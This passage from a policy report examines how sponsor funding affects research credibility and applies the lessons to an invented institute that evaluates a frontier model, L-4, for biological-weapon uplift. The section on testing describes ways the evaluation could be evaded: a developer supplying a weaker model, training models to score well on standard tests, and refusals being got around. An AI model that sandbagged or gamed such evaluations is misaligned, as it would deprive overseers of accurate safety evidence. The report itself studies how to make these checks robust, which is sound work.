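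Some of the program's findings were bad for BP. Steve Murawski, a fisheries biologist whom the program funded, found that skin lesions on Gulf fish had largely disappeared in the years after the spill. Together with laboratory work, this suggested that oil had caused the lesions, and he called it "a smoking gun". He also said the oil would remain in the Gulf for decades. NOAA, a federal agency that helps assess the damage from oil spills, describes the program as independent of BP's influence. Its description carries some weight because the agency was on the other side of the damage claims. Most of the other praise comes from people who ran the program or received its money.

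GoMRI shows that a research body can gain credibility without joint funding, even when the funder can withdraw. BP paid in quarterly installments and could leave if the board found the research poor or slow, if the work strayed from the call for proposals, or if someone misused the money. If BP was still dissatisfied 90 days after complaining, it could stop paying and design its own process for distributing the remaining money. But the contract gave BP no right to do what the football league did and leave because it disliked a research team or a result. Limiting the reasons for leaving may have mattered more than a promise never to leave.

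BP also had less to gain from distorting the science than NRDC had feared. The contract kept the program separate from the government's legal assessment of the damage, and the alliance's participation gave BP no defense against damage claims. The alliance contributed no money, but it could object if BP overreached. GoMRI is therefore better evidence for sharing control than for letting a company run its own research fund.

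A second program comes closer to NRDC's proposal. Under settlements of criminal charges over the spill, BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, agreed to pay the National Academy of Sciences $500 million between 2013 and 2018. The money goes into an endowment for the academy to spend within 30 years, according to the National Academies' *The Gulf Research Program* (2014). The academy receives the money whether or not its work pleases either company. DuPont's payment for the C8 science panel, also under a legal settlement, had a similar advantage. Companies seldom give up this much control unless a disaster or a lawsuit forces them to, so an institute that hopes to prevent disasters may have to accept funding that leaves companies with more control.

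### How much a sponsor's money matters

The best measure of the sponsor effect comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined studies that compared company-funded trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. It included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

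Company-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), though the review rated this evidence as low quality. By the first estimate, if 60 of every 100 independent trials favored a product, about 76 of every 100 company-funded trials would.

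An effect of this size is large enough to mislead doctors but hard to detect in any one body's work. A researcher would need about 130 studies of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 60 and 76 percent. The Health Effects Institute took decades to complete nearly 400 studies, reviews and reanalyses on many different questions.

The usual checks on a trial's methods did not explain the difference. Company-funded trials were about as good as the others at assigning patients randomly and following them up, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often. Some of the bias may come from choices these checks don't cover, such as which treatment to compare the product with. Companies may also prefer to test products they already expect to work, which would produce more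 favorable results without any bias. If the bias comes from the design, a review committee that sees only the finished study will struggle to correct it.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on mixed funding. Among influential trials that only companies paid for, 279 of 303 (92 percent) favored the sponsor's product, compared with 85 of 106 (80 percent) where companies shared the cost with other funders. Unfavorable results were therefore two and a half times as common with mixed funding.

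The other funders may not explain the difference in results. COVID-19 trials were less likely than others to rely only on company money, and they also failed more often. Control of the analysis differed too, with company analysts alone handling the data in 37 percent of the trials with only company money and 4 percent of the rest. Full protocols were public for 92 percent of the trials with only company money and 72 percent of the rest, so publishing the protocol did not prevent favorable results. Data from only one of the 303 trials were already available to others.

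These figures concern companies testing their own products, so they don't apply directly to research on air pollution or oil spills. They do suggest that a second funder may help somewhat, but that much still depends on who designs and analyzes the study.

### Other explanations for the institute's record

The Health Effects Institute may have kept its credibility for reasons that have little to do with its structure, such as having a subject that can be measured. Researchers can count deaths and particles, and a second team can repeat the calculations, as Krewski's did. Measurement probably helped, but the alcohol trial lost its credibility even though heart attacks can also be counted. The disputed carbon monoxide research of the 1970s also involved measurement.

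Small budgets are a less convincing explanation. The institute's early budget was perhaps too small to make the institute worth capturing, but TERA's was smaller, and GoMRI planned to spend $50 million a year. The money at stake in the results matters more than the research budget, and the air pollution reanalysis put enough at stake to make the institute an obvious target.

The founders' eminence is harder to dismiss as an explanation for this trust. Archibald Cox at the institute and Rita Colwell at GoMRI each gave a new body credibility before it had results, so the two cases can't show how much of the trust came from the founders and how much from the rules. Colwell's reputation may even have helped her get some of the rules, since she could refuse the job without them. CHAI's board included people from Mayo Clinic and Stanford, and those famous names were not enough to secure trust,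 but both institutions had a stake in the testing. The institute kept both sponsors for 25 years after Cox stepped down, so its credibility did not depend on his presence, though it may still have benefited from the reputation he helped build.

The most serious problem is that people forget institutes that fail quietly. At a 1999 workshop reported by Guston and colleagues, Charles Powers, a founder of the Health Effects Institute, named several other organizations that he thought built trust in a similar way, including Clean Sites Inc., the Institute for Evaluating Health Risks and the Industriplex Custodial Trust. None became a standard example. If ten bodies had adopted the Health Effects Institute's rules and nine had closed for lack of money or interest, the survivor would still look like proof that the rules work.

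The failures are not a fair sample either. The football and alcohol cases are well known because reporters exposed them, and other partnerships with the same weaknesses may have produced sound research without making the news. Comparing a famous success with famous scandals probably makes the design look more effective than it is. A better test would identify joint institutes at their founding and follow all of them. Gujarat's randomized trial is the only case here that came close to this.

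### Being trusted and being right

Most of the outcomes in the table describe trust, which is only loosely connected to accuracy. Investors trusted the credit ratings that failed in 2008, while industry distrusted the Six Cities study, whose calculations turned out to be almost entirely correct. Cash and colleagues note that credibility can change as people learn whether the scientists were right, but also that people more readily believe information that others already believe. A good or bad reputation can therefore persist even when the work doesn't justify it.

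It also matters whose trust a body has, because the people a finding affects can have good reason to question it even when the body's sponsors agree on it. The Health Effects Institute won over its two sponsors early, but Powers told the workshop that the institute had taken a long time to learn that environmental groups, local communities and the United Auto Workers also needed to be involved.

Only Gujarat's repeated readings measured accuracy directly. The institute kept its sponsors' support even though it published results that hurt each of them. But its reanalysis tested other people's studies, so it provides little evidence of how often the institute's own are wrong. A research institute could estimate its error rate by having outsiders repeat a random sample of its studies from the original data. The air pollution reanalysis cost about $900,000, so an institute the same size could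 afford only a few full checks, but random selection would stop it from choosing the studies it was surest of.

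## Taking one frontier model through a jointly governed institute

In this invented case, an AI company called Larkfield plans to release a model called L-4 in eight weeks. Larkfield and two other companies share the cost of a testing institute with a government science department. The institute copies the Health Effects Institute's rules: both sides approve new board members, a research committee oversees the work, and a separate review committee judges it. The institute reports on models but cannot approve or block them.

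The institute tests L-4 for several dangers. This example follows one of them, whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

| Step | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Once a year | Research committee, after asking sponsors |
| Danger threshold | Before anyone has tested L-4 | Research committee, after public comment |
| Test team | Week 1 | A draw among qualified teams |
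| Access | Week 1, on terms signed in advance | An arbitrator, if there is a dispute |
| Testing | Weeks 2 to 6 | The team, following a published plan |
| Separate review | Week 7 | Review committee |
| Company's reply | Early in week 8 | Larkfield writes it; the review committee rules on corrections |
| Publication | End of week 8 | The institute, with a panel to rule on secrets |
| Retest | After an update | Research committee |

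### Before the eight weeks begin

The agenda is the easiest step for a sponsor to distort, because few people notice when a question is left out. Larkfield might steer the committee away from a subject where its models do badly, and the government might want evidence for a law it has already drafted. If the government wants to buy surveillance tools and Larkfield wants to sell them, neither will ask how well L-4 can track people. The committee therefore reserves part of every evaluation for questions that no sponsor proposed.

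The next step is to choose the threshold. Untrained volunteers will attempt a harmless stand-in for part of the weapon work, half of them with L-4 and half without. Based on earlier trials, the committee expects about 10 percent to succeed without the model. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent, a standard statistical test needs about 62 people in each group, and for a rise to 20 percent it needs about 199.

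Larkfield can reasonably argue for the higher threshold because nobody can run the larger trial in eight weeks. A government that wanted to restrict the company could push for the lower one. The committee publishes both calculations, takes comments and settles on a rise of 20 percentage points. That number is still a judgment, but the committee made it before anyone knew L-4's score.

### Access and testing

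Three teams are qualified to run the trial, and the institute draws one by lot. If Larkfield could object at this stage, it might reject two teams on security grounds and get the one it prefers. So each company has to raise any objections to the teams at the start of the year, before the first draw.

The team works at Larkfield's offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive records to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to share. A summary can leave out the important part, so the team would need to check a random sample of summaries against the originals.

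Larkfield could also supply a weaker model than the one it means to release. To guard against this, the team records a digital fingerprint of L-4 and compares it with that of the released version. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if the files do. It does not cover the filters and tools around the model, so the team has to test those too. Larkfield could still waste time by granting access late, so the final report will state how many days of working access the team had.

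The novices use a version of L-4 that does not refuse dangerous requests, since someone may later find a way around the refusals. In the first batch, 6 of 62 people succeed without the model and 12 of 62 succeed with it, a difference of 9.7 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much chance typically moves such a difference, is 6.27 points. The plan allows for a second batch, and looking at the data twice gives chance two opportunities to mislead, so the team uses a margin of 2.18 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96:

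9.7 ± 2.18 × 6.27 = −4 to 23 percentage points.

The increase is not statistically significant, but the range does not rule out a rise above the danger threshold either. The plan treats this result as inconclusive and requires a second batch of the same size. With both batches together, 12 of 124 succeed without L-4 and 22 of 124 with it:

8.1 ± 2.18 × 4.34 = −1 to 18 percentage points.

The whole range is now below 20, so the team reports that L-4 probably does not cross the threshold, without claiming that the model is harmless.

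### Review, reply and publication

The review committee, which had no part in the trial, notices that a quarter of the volunteers had taken a university biology course and were not really novices. Among the rest, 8 of 93 people succeeded alone and 16 of 93 with the model, which gives a range of −2 to 19 points for the difference. The conclusion still holds, but only narrowly, and the committee says so in its critique. A sponsor could try to delay the report at this point by producing new evidence, but under the institute's rules, anything that arrives after week 6 goes into the company's reply instead.

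Companies should have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. Larkfield has two working days and a page limit for its reply, which stops it from overwhelming the committee with objections. The committee decides which corrections to accept, and the institute prints everything in the reply except what the secrecy panel withholds.

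The public report gives the model's fingerprint, the threshold, the number of volunteers, the results and the critique. It leaves out the tasks and the questions that got the most useful answers from L-4. A panel of three people, none of whom works for a sponsor, decides what to withhold and lists each omission with a reason. Larkfield can ask for an omission but has no vote. But the government might classify the whole trial, and a contract can't override secrecy law.

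Larkfield releases L-4 on schedule. Six weeks later it issues an update that is better at solving laboratory problems. Kalkar and colleagues propose tying every finding to one version of a system, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop holding. So the institute marks its report as out of date and runs a short retest. If the scores have risen sharply, it also runs another novice trial. Larkfield could try to avoid this by splitting a large update into ten small ones. The research committee can prevent that by comparing each update with the last version it fully tested.

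### What it would cost

Britain's AI Security Institute is a rough guide to the budget needed. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, or at most about £660,000 for each of them, but that money must cover other staff and running costs too. It also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, while a new body might have to pay for its computing.

Suppose that a full evaluation needs 20 people for ten weeks each, including preparation, and that a working year has 44 weeks. The cost is

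20 × (10 ÷ 44) × £660,000 = £3.0 million.

This seems about the right size. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million (£3.7 million) in 2026.

Suppose also that each of the three companies submits two major models and four large updates a year, and that a retest costs a quarter as much as a full evaluation. The last four amounts in this table are assumptions.

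| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations | 6 × £3.0 million | £18 million |
| Retests | 12 × £0.75 million | £9 million |
| Novice trials | 6 × 250 people × £2,000 | £3 million |
| Separate review | | £3 million |
| Research on test methods, and training | | £6 million |
| Repeat tests and disputes | | £6 million |
| Secure rooms and extra computing | | £3 million |
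| Total | | £48 million |

If the government pays half, it contributes £24 million and each company £8 million. The government's share is a little over a third of what Britain already gives the AI Security Institute each year. That institute is also due to get an extra £120 million over an unspecified period, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

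British officials have already accepted some company money for this kind of work. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI behave as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A company can more easily give a grant for general research than pay a fee for tests it might fail.

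### If a sponsor stops paying

If Larkfield left, the institute would lose £8 million. But it would also stop testing Larkfield's models, which would save

2 × £3.0 million + 4 × £0.75 million + 2 × £0.5 million = £10 million.

The institute would be £2 million better off but would know nothing about a third of the models it was set up to study. Larkfield's power over the institute therefore comes mainly from controlling access to its model. If Larkfield left, the other two companies would be tempted to follow, since they would be paying for tests that a rival avoided.

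A rule requiring equal shares would also make this a financial problem. The two remaining companies would pay £16 million, and the government would cut its own payment to match. Income would fall to £32 million but costs only to £38 million, leaving a £6 million gap. In 1993 the National Academy advised the Health Effects Institute to worry less about balanced funding, and that advice would be worth following here.

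Losing the government would do more damage. The companies' £24 million would exactly cover the full evaluations, the novice trials and the separate review, leaving nothing for retests, better methods, repeat tests or the institute's own secure rooms. The testers would therefore depend on the companies for space and computing, and no remaining sponsor would watch for bias in the companies' favor.

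Funding commitments that always run three years ahead would limit the damage if a company or the government withdrew. The company would still owe £24 million, and the government would owe £72 million. But a new parliament can usually cancel what an old one promised, and Larkfield could keep paying while refusing access.

### A verdict in weeks, from a small group of payers and testers

The Health Effects Institute funds research that takes years. Larkfield's eight-week schedule, by contrast, is possible only because the committee settled the threshold, the teams and the access terms in advance. But an institute can prepare only for dangers it has thought of. If the team discovers an unfamiliar danger in week 5, there will be no threshold for it and little time to agree on one. Developers may also learn how to score well on a standard test and train their models accordingly.

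Models can improve substantially even in eight weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mainly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, the leading models' horizon grows by about 43 percent in eight weeks.

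The small number of possible sponsors is harder to fix. Nineteen makers of vehicles and engines sponsor the Health Effects Institute, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them. The AI institute could also ask businesses that build products on frontier models to pay. Kalkar and colleagues describe two examples of industry funding: the International Accord, under which clothing brands pay for factory safety programs on a sliding scale, and the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 toward FDA review of their products. Joining the accord is voluntary, and the drug fees required an act of Congress. Adding payers would also do little to secure access to the models, which only the developers can grant. Some of the new payers would depend on L-4 for their own products and would want it to pass.

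The institute would also have too few evaluators. Its budget implies about 50 technical employees, roughly half as many as the AI Security Institute has. Each full evaluation would occupy 20 of them, so if three companies released models in the same month, one might have to wait. METR already warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may force it to measure some models late and skip others. Wallich, who manages a fellowship for AI safety researchers, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that safety staffing at public institutions is not growing as fast as private AI research.

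Training new evaluators would ease the shortage in a few years, if AI companies did not hire them first. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, which would make evaluators more independent but reduce the supply further. For example, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and a strict rule might have barred her from the job.

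### Measurements that do not settle the question

The novice trial produced a clear answer partly because the team could count successes. Many questions about frontier models are harder to answer. METR's time horizons, which are among the best-known measurements of AI ability, have very wide confidence intervals. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for the next version, Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

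Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. The best models could also do nearly all the tasks in the set, which made it hard to tell them apart. Her colleague David Rein warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", as Understanding AI reported. If an institute had set a danger threshold of 40 hours, Opus 4.6 could have been well below or well above it.

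METR's November report added longer tasks and found time horizons of up to 27 hours in public models. METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tests may be better evidence of whether AI could take over AI research, but they need human graders, who are slower than automatic scoring and may disagree.

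Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. An institute could therefore set some thresholds relative to an earlier model it had tested the same way. Choosing that model is difficult, because a harmless predecessor doesn't show how much more ability would be dangerous.

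Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to say publicly when no method can yet answer a question. This is honest, but Larkfield still has to decide in week 8 whether to release L-4. It will be tempted to treat "no valid test" as permission, while a hostile government could treat it as a failure. Good results on safeguards may not last. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

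### Results too sensitive to print

Larkfield's report withheld only the details that could help an attacker. For other questions, the evidence itself may be secret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

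Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment where they might have disagreed with it.

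A jointly governed institute could do somewhat better by giving the full evidence to its review committee and publishing that committee's critique. Readers would then have two independent judgments instead of one. Reviewers of classified results would need security clearances from the government, which could exclude a reviewer it disliked by denying the clearance, without changing the institute's appointment rules.

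### The government as customer and opponent

Governments want frontier models for their own use, whereas the carmakers' regulator did not buy most of their cars. This can lead to serious conflict, as it did between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

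The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that a federal court in California had found a month earlier that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Suppose Larkfield were in a similar dispute when L-4 reached the institute. The company would fear that officials might use an unfavorable result against it in court, and could reasonably hesitate to hand over its records. If the dispute ended in a large military contract, the same officials might prefer a favorable result. The best protection is probably to route the government's money through a science department and forbid the institute from sharing unpublished evidence with officials who buy AI or are in litigation with a sponsor. But the science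 department and those officials answer to the same president or prime minister, who can overrule the department or cut its budget. An institute sponsored by several governments would be less vulnerable to pressure from any one of them, but slower to agree on a board.

### Three possible jobs

Larkfield's case assumes that the institute runs release tests itself. The institute could instead check whether other people's tests measure what they are supposed to, or step in only when someone disputes a result.

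| Role | Time available | What the institute needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running release tests | Weeks | A large staff and early access to every model | Each verdict can cost a sponsor a launch |
| Validating tests that others run | Months | Data on many models, and experts in measurement | A sound test can still be run badly |
| Re-examining disputed results | Weeks to months | The original model, records and data | The answer may come after the harm |

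Release testing fits the Health Effects Institute's design least well. That institute usually studies a pollutant that many companies emit, so a bad result rarely hurts only one sponsor. A release test judges a single company's model days before a launch that may be worth billions, which gives that company a strong reason to fight the testing institute.

Validation spreads the consequences more evenly among sponsors, because they can't easily predict whose model a better test will favor. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science reviews of whether an examination method has enough evidence behind it. An institute could do the same for the novice trial by checking whether success at the harmless task predicts success at real laboratory work.

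The institute could also check a company's reasoning. METR (2026) concluded in May that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report drew on a staff survey whose sample size and framing METR considered inadequate. To catch well-designed tests that were run badly, the institute could inspect a random selection of evaluations, as Kalkar and colleagues propose for the body that would oversee evaluators.

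Re-examination is closest to what the Health Effects Institute did with the Six Cities study, and it can take little work when the data are public. METR publishes data and code for its time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler had AI write almost all the code for the other check, but still had to ask METR for unpublished data to test one possible bias.

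Companies are unlikely to publish the records behind a test like Larkfield's, so an outsider could not do the same there, but an institute with access agreed in advance could. Its contracts would have to require companies to keep every tested model and its records, since METR could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in once OpenAI had deactivated it.

An institute that validated methods and re-examined disputes, but ran no release tests, could drop the first three items in the budget. That would save £30 million and leave £18 million, with £9 million coming from the government and £3 million from each company. The institute would also need far fewer people at short notice. But somebody else would have to test L-4 before its release. Unless a law or contract required otherwise, Larkfield would choose the tester, and the institute might learn of a bad test only after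 the model was in use.
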